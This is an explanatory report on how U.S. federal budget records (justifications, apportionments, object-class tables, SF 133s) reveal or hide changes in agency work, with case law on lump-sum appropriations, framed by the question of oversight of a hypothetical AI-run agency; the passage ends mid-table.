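# What federal budget documents show about agency activity, and whether an AI-run agency could change its work without notice

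## How does Congress fund an agency, and what records does that leave?

Federal budget documents are the papers and data files that record how U.S. government agencies request, receive and account for money. Congress, the agencies, the Treasury and the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) each write some of them. Their main purpose is to control spending, but legislators, auditors and journalists also read them to learn what an agency is doing. How well the documents show this matters for any agency, and it would matter more for an AI-run agency, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the day-to-day choices about which work to do.

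The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. Each year Congress considers twelve regular appropriations bills, which it often combines into larger acts. The bills cover a fiscal year that runs from October 1 to September 30. The basic unit of an appropriations act is an unnumbered paragraph. Each paragraph corresponds to an appropriation account, which is a sum that Congress provides for stated purposes and that budget officials track as one unit. Most of these sums are lump-sum appropriations, which cover several programs or purposes without dividing the money among them in the law. A line item is an amount set for one specific purpose, either in the law or in a table that accompanies it.

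Each account is divided into programs, projects or activities (PPAs), which Congress uses to measure changes in spending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, publishes the standard definitions in *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005). According to the glossary, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the agencies identify the PPAs of an annually funded account by looking at committee reports and the agencies' own budget justifications. An agency therefore helps define the categories that others later use to judge whether it has moved money.

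An agency incurs an obligation when it legally commits to pay, such as by signing a contract or employing someone. An outlay is the payment that settles the obligation, sometimes in a later year. If an agency orders a boat in September and pays on delivery in April, the obligation belongs to one fiscal year and the outlay to the next. Obligations are therefore a better guide than outlays to what an agency decided to do and when.

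### One year's money, from request to "actual"

Fiorentino (2022) followed one account through the whole cycle for fiscal 2020 in *Reporting on Agency Budget Execution*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research staff of Congress. The account pays the salaries and expenses of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the part of the Department of Labor that compiles official figures on jobs and prices. It is an easy case because no money was transferred into or out of the account.

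Budget preparation starts about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Agencies send their requests to OMB in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year. OMB examiners check the requests against the President's priorities and return decisions, which agencies can appeal. The President's budget is due in Congress on the first Monday in February, but it is often late in years when a new President takes office. An agency's original request generally stays inside the executive branch, so outsiders usually cannot tell how it differed from what OMB allowed the agency to request. A few agencies, however, have legal authority to send their requests directly to Congress.

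For fiscal 2020 the President proposed $590 million for the bureau's account: $550 million for operations and $40 million to move its headquarters. The bureau also expected $99 million from a trust fund and reimbursements, so it planned obligations of $689 million. It divided that total among its PPAs in its budget justification, the document in which an agency explains and defends its request to the appropriations committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Agency Justification of the President's Budget* (2022), most agencies must clear the text with OMB before releasing it. The justification therefore presents the administration's case as well as the agency's.

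In May 2019 the House Appropriations Committee issued a report recommending how to split the lump sum among the bureau's activities. Its Senate counterpart issued no official report that year. The act became law on December 20, 2019, almost three months into the fiscal year, and provided $587 million. Of this, $27 million was for the headquarters move and stayed available for five years, an example of a line item inside an account. The act provided the remaining $560 million for the bureau's "necessary expenses" in that one year and did not divide it among the bureau's statistical programs.

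That division was in the explanatory statement, the text and tables published with an appropriations act. Its table listed the amount the bureau had proposed for each PPA beside the amount Congress settled on. Agencies generally follow such tables, whether or not the figures are legally binding, because the committees that wrote them will also write next year's bill.

The bureau still could not spend the money until OMB apportioned it, which means dividing an agency's funds by period or by purpose in a way that legally binds the agency. The deadline is 20 days before the fiscal year starts or 30 days after enactment, whichever is later. OMB's public site has no apportionments from 2020, so Fiorentino reproduced the bureau's apportionment for fiscal 2022. It split $702.7 million into four quarterly amounts, the first $263.4 million, and had no footnotes. An apportionment like this controls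 how fast an agency spends, but not how it divides the money among programs. OMB can be more specific, apportioning by project or attaching footnotes that set conditions. The *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) counts 182 apportionments in fiscal 2026 into which OMB wrote separate spending plans. Protect Democracy, the advocacy group that produced the scorecard, considers the practice an abuse.

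Public access to apportionments is recent and disputed. OMB did not ordinarily share them outside the executive branch until 2022, when Congress ordered it to post each one within two business days of approval, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington. In March 2025 OMB shut the website down, arguing that the documents were deliberative and sometimes sensitive. GAO answered that a legally binding decision cannot be deliberative. The courts sided against OMB, and the site came back that August, as Roll Call's *White House restores spending database it sought to keep secret* (2025) reported. In January 2026 a district court held that OMB was violating the disclosure law, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *DeLauro Statement on Court Ordering OMB to Stop Concealing Government Spending Information* (2026).

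After enactment, the bureau also had to send Congress an operating plan, which shows how an agency will divide its funds. The 2020 act required the plan to show, for each PPA, any amount that differed from the explanatory statement. Once sent, the plan is the baseline for measuring later changes.

OMB publishes a monthly account of each agency's obligations, known by its form number, SF 133. By September 30, 2020, the bureau had obligated $660.0 million of the $660.6 million in one-year money and collections available to it, leaving about $515,000. It had obligated none of the $27 million for the move. The form gives one figure for the bureau's direct obligations, $627.5 million, and one for work that others reimbursed, $32.6 million, with no breakdown by program. Those lines follow the quarterly apportionment, so a reader could track the total each month but couldn't tell whether price surveys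 had grown at the expense of employment surveys.

USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site, sorts obligations by program activity, but the quality of its data has been uneven. In 2021, 19 of 58 agency inspectors general found errors when they compared their agencies' submissions to the site with the SF 133 figures. Nobody independently audits the SF 133s, but auditors examine the year-end financial statements that should agree with them.

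The last record is a column in a later budget. Each year's Budget Appendix, the volume with account-by-account detail, has three columns for every account: actual figures for the year that has ended, estimates for the current year and proposals for the next. In February 2020, the Appendix estimated the bureau's 2020 obligations at $690 million. The "2020 actual" column, published on May 28, 2021, almost eight months after the fiscal year ended, showed $660 million. The headquarters money that the bureau had not yet used was about equal to most of the difference. This delay is normal. The fiscal 2027 budget, which carries actual data for fiscal 2025 (White House, 2026), came out in April 2026, so an agency's choice in October 2024 reached an "actual" column about a year and a half later.

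The records differ in who may read them and in whether they tie the agency's hands.

| Record | Writer and recipient | Public? | Binding on the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to OMB | Agency to OMB | Generally not | No |
| Budget justification | Agency, after OMB clearance, to the appropriations subcommittees | Yes; a 2021 law requires central posting online | No |
| Committee report | House or Senate Appropriations Committee, to its chamber and the agency | Yes | Generally not, though agencies tend to comply |
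| Appropriations act | Congress and the President, to the agency | Yes | Yes |
| Explanatory statement | Appropriations leaders in Congress, to both chambers and the agency | Yes | Generally not, unless the act adopts its terms |
| Apportionment | OMB to the agency | Yes, by law since 2022; offline for part of 2025 | Yes |
| Operating plan | Agency to the appropriations committees | Varies | Serves as the baseline for later changes |
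| SF 133 | Agency data, which OMB publishes | Yes | No; it reports past obligations |
| Notice of a mid-year change | Agency to the appropriations committees | No, apart from Defense Department notices | Where an act demands notice, the agency may not make the change without it |
| "Actual" column | Agency and OMB, to Congress | Yes | No; it reports past obligations |

The public can read almost all the budget documents written before the fiscal year begins or after it ends. When plans change during the year, agencies send notices to two congressional committees, and these notices generally aren't published.

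### Three ways to move money after enactment

Storms, recessions and new administrations can disrupt a division of funds that an agency drafted two years earlier, so Congress gives agencies some flexibility to move money. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) sorts the possible moves into three kinds: choice within a PPA, reprogramming and transfer.

Suppose a Harbor Safety Office has an Operations account with a lump sum of $100 million. The explanatory statement divides it into two PPAs, $70 million for Inspections and $30 million for Research. The office also has a separate Vessels account of $40 million.

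An agency's first kind of choice is how to divide the money within a PPA. The office had planned to spend $50 million of its Inspections money on cargo ships and $20 million on ferries. Midway through the year it moves many of its cargo inspectors to the ferry docks, and the split becomes $40 million and $30 million. Inspections still costs $70 million. The office needs no one's permission and sends no advance notice, as long as it follows the law's general rule that agencies spend appropriations only on the purposes for which Congress made them. In practice that rule is loose, because it also covers expenses that Congress did not name if they are necessary to a purpose that Congress did name.

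Reprogramming means moving funds from one use to another within the same account. If the office shifts $5 million from Research to Inspections, the account still totals $100 million, but the PPAs are now $75 million and $25 million and no longer match the table. An agency may do this unless a statute restricts it, because GAO regards the power as inherent in managing funds. Appropriations acts commonly require the agency to notify the appropriations committees beforehand, typically by 15 days, if the change exceeds a certain size or creates or ends a program. Other changes don't require this notice.

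A transfer moves funds from one account to another. For example, the office might move $2 million from Operations to Vessels to buy a patrol boat. A transfer is unlawful unless a statute specifically allows it, and these statutes usually set a ceiling and require notice. In fiscal 2020, the Department of Labor could transfer no more than 1 percent of its discretionary funds, and only if the transfer did not increase any PPA by more than 3 percent.

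The line between choice within a PPA and reprogramming is less clear than the example suggests. Suppose the office lets some inspectors go and moves $6 million from their pay to a contract for automated inspection software, all within the Inspections PPA. Riccard and Fiorentino count a shift among salaries, rent and other kinds of expense within one PPA as ordinary discretion. Yet they also quote GAO's glossary, which defines reprogramming to include moving money from one object class (a category of what the government buys, such as salaries or contract services) to another. Whether the office must notify Congress depends on the wording of its own appropriations act, and some acts specifically address contracting out work that federal employees perform.

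The change to ferry inspections is harder to detect from outside. A seventh of the Inspections budget was redirected, and some cargo ships missed inspections they would otherwise have had, but the figures for the account and both PPAs did not change. Real schedules can be even less detailed. In GovInfo's *Other Independent Agencies*, a chapter of the fiscal 2026 Budget Appendix, the 400 Years of African-American History Commission has $3 million of obligations for 2024 on a single line, labeled "Direct program activity", with a code that marks the money as grants. A reader can see how much the commission committed and in what form, but not what any grant was for. The whole chain of records tracks money by account, period, program and type of purchase.

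## What do budget justifications and object-class tables show about an agency's work?

Each year an agency describes its work in words in its budget justification and in figures in the Budget Appendix. OMB sets the rules for both in Circular A-11, its annually updated manual of budget instructions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under these rules, an agency must tell OMB much more about how it does its work than it must tell Congress.

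### What an agency must explain

Section 51 of the circular, OMB's *Basic Justification Materials* (2025), covers an agency's September request to OMB. The agency must justify all its programs and activities in writing. OMB asks for the full cost of each program where possible, a comparison of its benefits and costs, and the findings of outside evaluators whether or not they support the proposed policy. An agency that expects a significant change in staffing must relate it to workload, strategic plans and any redesign of its work. Agencies count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is a year of full-time work by one person, or of half-time work by two.

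OMB may also call for workload analyses, unit costs and productivity trends. These are the parts of the submission that come closest to describing employees' daily work. For example, a ship-inspection office might report how many vessels it expected to inspect and how many staff hours each inspection took.

Like the rest of the request, this material normally stays inside the executive branch. OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025), Section 22 of the circular, sets out what must be in the separate justification that goes to Congress and the public. The justification must describe the agency's activities and proposals in detail for each PPA. It must also include or serve as a performance plan, with goals that the agency later reports results against.

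Congress has added other items over the years. Some are minor, such as how much an agency wants for training its purchasing staff and which of its required reports it considers outdated. A more useful item is the list of recommendations from GAO and the agency's own inspector general that have been open for at least a year, with the status of each. The agency must post the package online within two weeks of sending it to Congress, except for classified and other exempt material.

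Section 22 does not separately require the public justification to explain changes in staffing or a redesign of the agency's work. Many agencies discuss these subjects anyway, partly because the law requires their performance plans to describe the processes, skills and technology they will use to reach their goals. But agencies can largely decide how much detail to give.

Even for the private submission, OMB tells agencies to identify only restructuring that saves money and results from investments in technology or other areas. Suppose the Harbor Safety Office, the imaginary agency from earlier examples, buys a system that chooses which ships to inspect. If the office can then employ fewer schedulers, it should report the change. But if the system costs as much as the schedulers did, the office has no savings to report, even if its inspectors now visit quite different ships.

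Agencies now report their IT investments and budgets under Section 55 of the circular, instead of sending OMB a statement of IT resources with their budget request. They must also give Congress enough information about the planning, funding and management of capital projects to assess them. That would cover a large new computer system, but not necessarily software that an agency rents by the month.

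An agency also writes its justification to argue for a funding request, which limits the document's value as a description. Once the President has decided on an amount, the agency must defend it, even if it originally wanted more. OMB enforces this when it clears the text, which it must receive at least five working days before Congress does. The text is therefore likely to make programs the President wants to expand look successful and programs the President wants to end look wasteful. The list of open audit recommendations partly corrects for this, because the agency's auditors wrote the criticisms in it.

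### The tables in the Budget Appendix

The figures in the Appendix are less open to this kind of selection because every account must use the same tables. Under OMB's *Budget Appendix and Print Materials* (2025), each account has a program and financing schedule, which divides its obligations by program activity and shows where the money came from. These program activities often match the account's PPAs but can be broader. Each account also has an object classification schedule, which divides the same obligations by what the agency bought.

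An account that pays employees also has an employment summary, which gives its FTEs, but an account that bought all of its labor from contractors would usually not have one.

The Harbor Safety Office's Operations account, with $70 million for Inspections and $30 million for Research, can show what each table would pick up.

| What the office does | Program table | Object-class table | Employment summary |
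|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigns researchers who cost $5 million to Inspections | Changes | No change | No change |
| Replaces $6 million of inspectors' work with automated inspection software | No change | Changes | Falls |
| Moves $10 million of inspectors' work from cargo ships to ferries | No change | No change | No change |

Even the employment summary does not show the move to ferries, the largest of the three changes. A reader could see the software purchase but could not tell from the object-class table whether the office had replaced inspectors or researchers, because that table covers the whole account.

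Reading the program and object-class tables together doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose that $60 million of the account went to pay and benefits and $40 million to contracts. Research cost $30 million, so it can account for at most $30 million of the pay. Both tables therefore fit any figure for inspectors' pay from $30 million to $60 million. At the low end, contractors do most of the inspection work, and at the high end, employees do almost all of it.

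Rounding hides smaller changes. Agencies report most amounts in whole millions of dollars, according to OMB's *The Budget Data System* (2025). In the fiscal 2026 Appendix, the 400 Years of African-American History Commission, which has a one-line program table, expected to obligate $3 million in 2025. The White House's fiscal 2027 edition lists the actual figure as $2 million. With rounding, the commission could have fallen short of its plan by almost $2 million or by only a few thousand dollars. The new edition also shows the commission receiving $3 million in 2026 but obligating nothing in 2026 or 2027. The table doesn't show whether the commission planned to stop its work or hadn't decided what to fund.

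### What the object classes record

OMB defines the object classes, the categories of what the government buys, in Section 83 of Circular A-11. The five major classes are personnel pay and benefits (codes in the 10s), contract services and supplies (20s), assets (30s), grants and fixed charges (40s), and everything else (90s). OMB divides these into 34 codes for direct obligations, which agencies finance from their own appropriations.

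The table below gives government-wide totals for the codes most useful for following an agency's work, and for a few that show how the system works. The 2025 estimates come from OMB's *Object Class Analysis* for fiscal 2026. The other columns come from the next edition (2026), which covers the fiscal 2027 budget.

| Code and object class | 2025 estimate ($ billion) | 2025 actual | 2027 estimate |
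|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 Pay of full-time permanent employees | 209.5 | 229.3 | 202.5 |
| 12.1 Civilian employees' benefits | 114.2 | 80.5 | 88.7 |
| 13.0 Benefits for former personnel | 314.0 | 118.5 | 127.6 |
| 21.0 Travel | 18.0 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| 23.1 Rent paid to the General Services Administration | 9.8 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| 25.1 Advisory and assistance services | 67.2 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| 25.2 Other services from non-federal sources | 261.9 | 310.2 | 293.5 |
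| 25.3 Goods and services from federal sources | 117.6 | 121.3 | 140.2 |
| 25.5 Research and development contracts | 130.2 | 122.3 | 282.4 |
| 25.7 Operation and maintenance of equipment | 68.5 | 67.1 | 98.8 |
| 31.0 Equipment | 186.4 | 205.1 | 365.0 |
| 41.0 Grants, subsidies and contributions | 2,677.9 | 2,705.8 | 2,636.3 |
| 92.0 Undistributed | 13.8 | 0 | −7.9 |
| 94.0 Financial transfers | 104.8 | 335.8 | 214.3 |
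| All classes, including those not listed | 9,898.9 | 9,999.4 | 10,974.4 |

Some of these rows, such as travel, are easy to interpret. A fall in an agency's payments to the General Services Administration, the government's landlord, usually means that the agency has given up space or is paying less for it. Contract services are harder to interpret. Code 25.2, which covers outside services that don't fit a more specific code, totaled $310 billion in 2025, more than the pay of all the government's full-time permanent civilian employees. The row shows that outside suppliers did the work but gives very little detail about it.

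An object class records what an agency bought, not how it used the purchase. OMB defines the classes by the kind of item the agency first obligated money for, regardless of the program it served. An inspector's plane ticket counts as travel whether the trip was to a shipyard or a conference.

Two agencies can do the same thing and report it differently, so object-class tables are better evidence of how an agency organized its work than of what the work produced. OMB's *Object Classification (MAX Schedule O)* (1999), an older edition of Section 83, gives the example of a building. If an agency's own employees construct it, their wages count as personnel pay. If the agency buys it from a contractor, the cost counts as land and structures. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation Volume 1, Appendix A* (2020) states the same principle for the military.

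Object-class tables show even less about work that one agency buys from another. Suppose the Harbor Safety Office pays the Coast Guard $2 million to run patrols. The office records the $2 million under code 25.3. The Coast Guard may use the money to pay its crews, but OMB's tables put all such reimbursed work on a single line, without dividing it into pay, travel or other categories. That line totaled $668 billion in 2025. The government-wide total also counts the patrol money twice, once for each agency.

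Agencies also use judgment when they assign spending to object classes. GAO's *Budget Object Classification* noted in 1994 that they could properly record the same outlay in any of several classes. For example, if one firm designs, installs and maintains a records system, an agency might reasonably record the payment as advisory services, other services or equipment maintenance.

GAO traced object classes to an older system of accounting by voucher, in which they helped control executive spending. As the budget grew more complicated, they came to supplement information about performance, but they kept some of their role in control. In 1993, for example, the administration and Congress tried to cut administrative costs by reducing obligations in certain classes. Such a target gives an agency a reason to record spending under a similar class instead, so a fall in a class that politicians are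 watching is weaker evidence of a real cut than a fall in a class they are ignoring.

### Estimates and "actual" figures

Only the "actual" column of the Appendix's three describes a completed year, and the budget-year column assumes appropriations that Congress has not yet passed. In the fiscal 2027 edition, for instance, research and development contracts more than double between 2025 and 2027. That increase is good evidence of what the administration wanted in April 2026, but not that anyone was doing more research.

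The estimates can also leave out changes that have already begun. A general note in the fiscal 2026 and 2027 editions of the *Object Class Analysis* warns that detailed estimates for the current year and the budget year, including estimates of FTEs, "may not reflect all of the management and administrative actions underway or planned" in agencies. An agency could therefore be reorganizing or cutting staff while its published estimates still describe the old arrangement.

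When OMB prepared the fiscal 2027 edition, Congress had not passed the 2026 appropriations bill for the Department of Homeland Security, and the department's stopgap funding had lapsed, so OMB filled in the 2026 column with the annual equivalent of the last stopgap level.

Some estimates have no object class. *Budget Object Class Including USSGL to Budget Object Classification Crosswalk (Schedule O)* (Tancre and Webb, 2026), a set of slides by two OMB officials, explains that agencies use the "undistributed" code when they cannot yet tell what they will buy. The code is valid only for estimates, so it is zero in the 2025 actual column. The 2027 figure is negative, so it lowers the total without showing which purchases would fall.

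Comparing the two editions gives a rough test of the 2025 estimates. The total was within about 1 percent of the actual figure, but some rows were far off. Benefits for former personnel were 62 percent below the estimate, and financial transfers were more than three times the estimate. Agencies probably moved some payments from one code to another, since the government did not cut its retirees' benefits by almost $200 billion in a year. OMB does not explain the change in the introduction to either edition.

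The pay figures are also easy to misread. Full-time permanent pay was 9 percent above the estimate, but civilian benefits were 30 percent below, and the two rows together were 4 percent below. The pay row alone would suggest a surge in hiring or a large raise. A change in coding could explain some of these differences, but the tables alone can't show how much.

Some of the detailed estimates were close to the actual amounts. The legislative branch, which includes Congress, GAO and the Library of Congress, expected to obligate $2,786 million for full-time permanent pay in 2025 and actually obligated $2,747 million.

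Even the "actual" figures depend on how well agencies code their transactions. In principle, each row is a sum of entries in an agency's ledgers. The Treasury Department's *USSGL Crosswalk* (2026) lists which ledger balances belong in which row for fiscal 2027 reporting. The row for full-time permanent pay includes a balance for obligations where the agency has neither received the service nor paid for it. The formula subtracts the balance at the start of the period from the balance at the end, so only the year's change counts.

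Agencies still enter the object-class figures for the Appendix in OMB's data system, which checks whether the numbers are consistent with one another. OMB plans to load the ledger data directly, starting with the 2027 actual figures in the fiscal 2029 budget, and to apply the full set of error checks a year later. Both dates are tentative, and in November 2024 OMB had hoped to start loading the data a year earlier than it now plans.

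The ledger data have gaps too. In the reporting period for February 2026, 521 Treasury accounts at 28 agencies still had balances under a default code that doesn't identify an object class. OMB has told agencies to clear these balances during fiscal 2026 and will not accept the code in fiscal 2027. Agencies can fix such problems, as 11 of them showed when they recently cleared the undistributed code from more than 150 accounts.

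This cleanup could be particularly useful for USAspending.gov, which publishes obligations by program activity and object class together. With accurate data, a reader could see how much of the Inspections money in the earlier example went to employees and how much to contractors. In August 2025, OMB planned to check automatically, from the start of fiscal 2027, that the object classes on the site matched the ledgers. The January and April 2026 plans that Tancre and Webb include no longer mention this check, only a ban on the undistributed code. For now, agencies are supposed to compare the two sets of figures and reconcile the differences themselves.

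### Reading the federal courts' figures

The federal courts' figures show why these tables are useful and why it is risky to read one row alone. The courts are not an executive agency, and the President must include their request in the budget unchanged, but they use the same object classes. The figures combine several accounts, the largest of which provides a lump sum for the salaries and expenses of most federal courts and their probation officers.

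| Object class | 2024 actual ($ million) | 2025 estimate | 2025 actual | 2026 estimate | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 Full-time permanent pay | 2,674 | 2,868 | 3,505 | 3,615 | 3,691 |
| 11.3 Pay of other employees | 1,086 | 1,085 | 457 | 473 | 491 |
| *Both pay rows together* | *3,760* | *3,953* | *3,962* | *4,088* | *4,182* |
| 21.0 Travel | 111 | 117 | 110 | 112 | 119 |
| 23.1 Rent paid to the General Services Administration | 1,129 | 1,198 | 1,193 | 1,253 | 1,280 |
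| 25.1 Advisory and assistance services | 856 | 937 | 800 | 909 | 922 |
| 25.2 Other services from non-federal sources | 776 | 687 | 702 | 1,094 | 912 |
| 25.7 Operation and maintenance of equipment | 48 | 51 | 172 | 191 | 198 |
| 31.0 Equipment | 379 | 429 | 385 | 470 | 492 |

Pay for permanent employees, in the first row, rose by $831 million in a year, or 31 percent, while pay for other employees, such as temporary and part-time staff, fell by $629 million. Together, the two rows rose by about 5 percent and came within $9 million of the estimate. Seen alone, the first row could look like the hiring of thousands of permanent employees. The courts could have converted many temporary jobs into permanent ones, but a simpler explanation is that they began to record many of the same people under a different code.

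The jump in equipment maintenance, from $48 million to $172 million, is harder to interpret. The courts might have taken on expensive new service contracts or moved old ones from another row. Advisory services fell by $56 million and other outside services by $74 million, which together would cover the increase. This suggests that the courts moved old contracts, but doesn't prove it.

A reader can tell that the courts spent about $4 billion on pay in 2025, more than three times what they spent on rent. Their travel costs hardly changed. They expected to spend much more on outside services in 2026 than in 2025, and then somewhat less in 2027.

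The figures show almost nothing about what court employees did. If half of the clerks who handled civil cases had spent the year on criminal cases instead, or if probation officers had made half as many visits, each twice as long, every number in the table could have been the same. A reader would have to look for such changes in statistics on cases and probation, which the courts collect separately from their budget.

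### Why the books are still useful evidence

The justifications and the Appendix are still among the best public evidence about agencies, partly because they have the same form every year. OMB must approve any change to an agency's program lines, normally in response to a request made by October 1, and the agency must keep using the old lines until OMB approves new ones. An agency therefore can't simply rename its program activities to hide a decline in one of them. Readers can follow many programs over many years and check each estimate against the actual figure that appears a year later.

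This protection depends on OMB's interest in preserving the detail. The President's budget may propose merging several accounts into one. In its instructions, OMB describes the purpose as greater flexibility through management at a higher level of aggregation, and adds that this must be balanced against public disclosure and control by the President and Congress. A merger matters a great deal to outside readers because, if Congress agrees to it, moves of money that used to be transfers, which needed authority in law, become moves within a single account.

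Dollar figures alone don't show whether an agency's pay costs rose because it had more people or because the same people earned more. The FTE count helps to separate the two. Many justifications go further than the Appendix and give FTEs for each PPA. If the Harbor Safety Office reported the same spending on Inspections for three years while its inspectors fell from 400 FTEs to 250, a reader would have good reason to think it had changed how it did inspections.

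Performance measures sometimes show a change that doesn't appear in any of the financial tables. Suppose the office's performance plan has separate targets for inspections of cargo ships and of ferries. If the office moves inspectors from cargo ships to ferries, it will probably miss the cargo target and exceed the ferry target, and it will have to report both results. If its only target is the total number of inspections, the same change might not show up. Whether the measures show a change therefore depends on who chose them and how finely they divided the work. The agency proposes the measures, although OMB instructs it to consult Congress on the format of the plan.

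Finally, members of Congress can question officials about the claims a justification puts on the record. Under OMB's Section 22, witnesses must give frank and complete answers. But OMB clears their written answers, and they must not volunteer personal opinions that conflict with the President's program or disclose what the agency originally requested from OMB. An official may therefore decline to say whether the agency asked for more inspectors, but should be able to say how many inspectors worked on cargo ships last year and how many on ferries, which the budget tables don't show.

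## Is an agency bound by the detail behind a lump sum?

An agency must generally obey the appropriations act and any other law that applies to its work. The tables in an explanatory statement and the instructions in a committee report are not part of the act, so an agency that departs from them usually breaks no law. When the Harbor Safety Office moves $5 million from Research to Inspections, for example, it is still spending Operations money on operations. GAO set out this rule in 1975 in a dispute over a Navy fighter plane, and the Supreme Court went further in 1993.

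### The Navy's choice of fighter

In the mid-1970s the Air Force and the Navy each wanted a new, cheaper fighter, and Congress hoped to save money by having them share a design. In the conference report explaining their compromise on fiscal 1975 defense appropriations, House and Senate negotiators set aside $20 million for the Navy's plane. They made it a "prerequisite" for using the money that the Navy adapt whichever fighter the Air Force selected.

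The Air Force selected the F-16. The Navy then chose what became the F/A-18, a descendant of the design that had lost the Air Force's competition. LTV Aerospace, which had joined with the F-16's maker to offer a version for aircraft carriers, protested to GAO that the Navy had ignored Congress's condition.

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, denied the protest in *LTV Aerospace Corporation* (1975). The act gave the Navy a lump sum for research and development without mentioning the fighter, and the condition appeared only in the report. Because Congress often writes spending limits into an act, the Comptroller General inferred that it does not intend a legal limit when it provides a lump sum without one.

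Giving every figure in a report the force of law would also have been impractical, because an agency would need new legislation whenever prices, wages or military needs differed from an estimate. The Comptroller General still warned agencies that ignoring such reports could strain their relations with Congress, and described a practical duty to follow them, though breaking that duty did not violate the law.

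GAO soon applied the same reasoning to much larger programs. It found that committee reports on the B-1 bomber did not limit the executive branch's choices about producing it, because neither the authorization act nor the appropriations act for fiscal 1977 contained such a limit. But officials could not use the Clinch River nuclear reactor's funding to wind the project down, because its authorizing statute described the purpose of the money as building and operating a demonstration plant.

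The rule also applies to staffing. When the appropriations committees recommended how the Immigration and Naturalization Service should distribute new positions, GAO advised that the service did not have to follow either recommendation because neither was in the bill. A committee therefore can't legally require an agency to put 400 inspectors on cargo ships by writing that number in its report.

### The Indian Children's Program

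The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). In 1978 the Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, used about $292,000 of its appropriation to start a pilot project for children with disabilities. The next year it asked Congress for $3.5 million to build a treatment center, but the appropriations act did not expressly provide the money.

The project continued as a small operation in the Albuquerque office. Each month, its 11 to 16 employees visited communities in New Mexico and southern Colorado and on the Navajo and Hopi reservations. No statute mentioned the program, and the Service paid for it from annual lump sums. But Congress knew about it because the Service described it in hearings year after year. In 1982 the House Appropriations Committee wrote that it was pleased to hear of the program's "continued success".

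In August 1985, when 426 children were receiving services, the Service ended direct treatment and reassigned the staff as consultants to programs across the country. It announced the decision in a memorandum to its offices and to the people who referred patients. Children eligible for treatment sued.

Two lower courts ruled for the children. The trial judge held that the Service should have published its plan and invited comments before acting, and ordered it to restart the program. The appeals court agreed. It found no statute or regulation that mentioned the program, but thought judges could review the decision based on the many references to the program in the legislative history of the appropriations acts, together with the government's special relationship with Native Americans.

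The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how people can challenge them, bars courts from reviewing choices that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. The justices put the division of a lump sum in this category because an agency has to weigh whether its resources are better spent on one program or another, whether a program is likely to succeed, and whether it can afford the program at all. The Service's statements to Congress about its plans were not legally binding. The Service also did not have to ask for public comment before it stopped.

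These facts resemble the Harbor Safety Office's move from cargo ships to ferries. In both cases, an agency reassigned a small staff, some people lost a service they had relied on, and no appropriation had to change.

Under the Court's ruling, an agency still may not disregard duties that a statute gives it, and Congress can always write restrictions into law. For example, the Service's 1985 appropriations act had barred it from taking out new leases on permanent structures unless an appropriations act provided for them in advance. The Court left the lower courts to consider the children's claim that the Service had violated their constitutional right to due process.

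In 1975, the Comptroller General decided that a report does not create a legal duty. In 1993, the Supreme Court decided a different question. It held that judges will not review whether an agency divided a lump sum reasonably, which protects even a careless choice.

*Second-Class Administrative Law* (Lawrence, 2024) criticizes the Court's decision. Courts normally presume that a person harmed by an "arbitrary and capricious" agency decision can challenge it. *Lincoln* reversed that presumption for decisions about lump sums, a category that Lawrence considers poorly defined. The justices relied on a tradition of refusing to review such decisions, but Lawrence found no such tradition before the case. The government's lawyer first argued explicitly for one in rebuttal, at the end of oral argument.

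If Lawrence is right, the case against judicial review is weaker than the opinion suggests. The tables would still not be binding, because the rule about committee reports doesn't depend on *Lincoln*. But an agency that expected to defend its choice in court would have to record its reasons, and outsiders could then read those reasons when the budget tables showed no change.

### What the law still forbids

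The general rule that limits agencies to the purposes Congress funded is section 1301(a) of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, known as the purpose statute. GAO uses a three-step test to decide whether a cost that an act does not name is a "necessary expense" of the appropriation:

1. The expense must have a logical relationship to the appropriation, by contributing to a purpose or function that the money covers.
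2. No law may prohibit it.
3. Congress must not have provided for it in some other way, such as in another appropriation.

Suppose the Harbor Safety Office wants to buy inspection software from its Operations account. The software helps with inspections, so it passes the first step. It passes the second if no law forbids the purchase, and the third if no other account covers it. A patrol boat would fail the third step even if it helped inspectors reach ships, because the office has a separate Vessels account for boats.

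GAO applies the third step strictly. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026) describes a case from the 1920s. One statute let courts in Alaska use fines and fees to maintain local jails, and a later appropriation paid for repairs to federal jails generally. When repairs to the jail in Nome cost more than the fees could cover, officials wanted to use the general appropriation. The wording of that appropriation covered the jail, but the Comptroller General refused because Congress had provided specifically for jails in Alaska. Where two appropriations fit equally well, an agency must choose one and keep using it at least until the next fiscal year, a rule budget lawyers call "pick and stick".

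These rules are good at stopping an agency from using the wrong account, but they do much less to control its choices within an account. Moving inspectors from cargo ships to ferries would easily pass the three-step test because both kinds of inspection are part of the office's work.

Duties in other statutes can be more restrictive. If a law required the office to inspect every cargo ship once a year, it would have to do so even if its funding came as a lump sum. In one actual case, Congress required the Interior Department to accept every qualifying contract under which a tribe would run a federal program, but did not appropriate enough to pay all the contractors in full. The government still owed each of them the full amount.

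### When a table becomes law

Congress can also give a table legal force by referring to it in the text of the act, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Congress uses this method to fund many of the local projects its members request. The act provides money for the projects listed in a named table, in the amounts shown there. In the acts that fund foreign aid, Congress has also used this method to make some of the table amounts legal minimums, with limited room to go below them.

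Small differences in wording therefore matter a great deal. Each version below would give the Harbor Safety Office $100 million for Operations, with the same table as before.

| Words in the act | What the office must do |
|---|---|
| "For operations, $100,000,000" | Spend the money on operations; the table is not binding |
| "... of which not less than $30,000,000 shall be for research" | Spend at least $30 million on Research |
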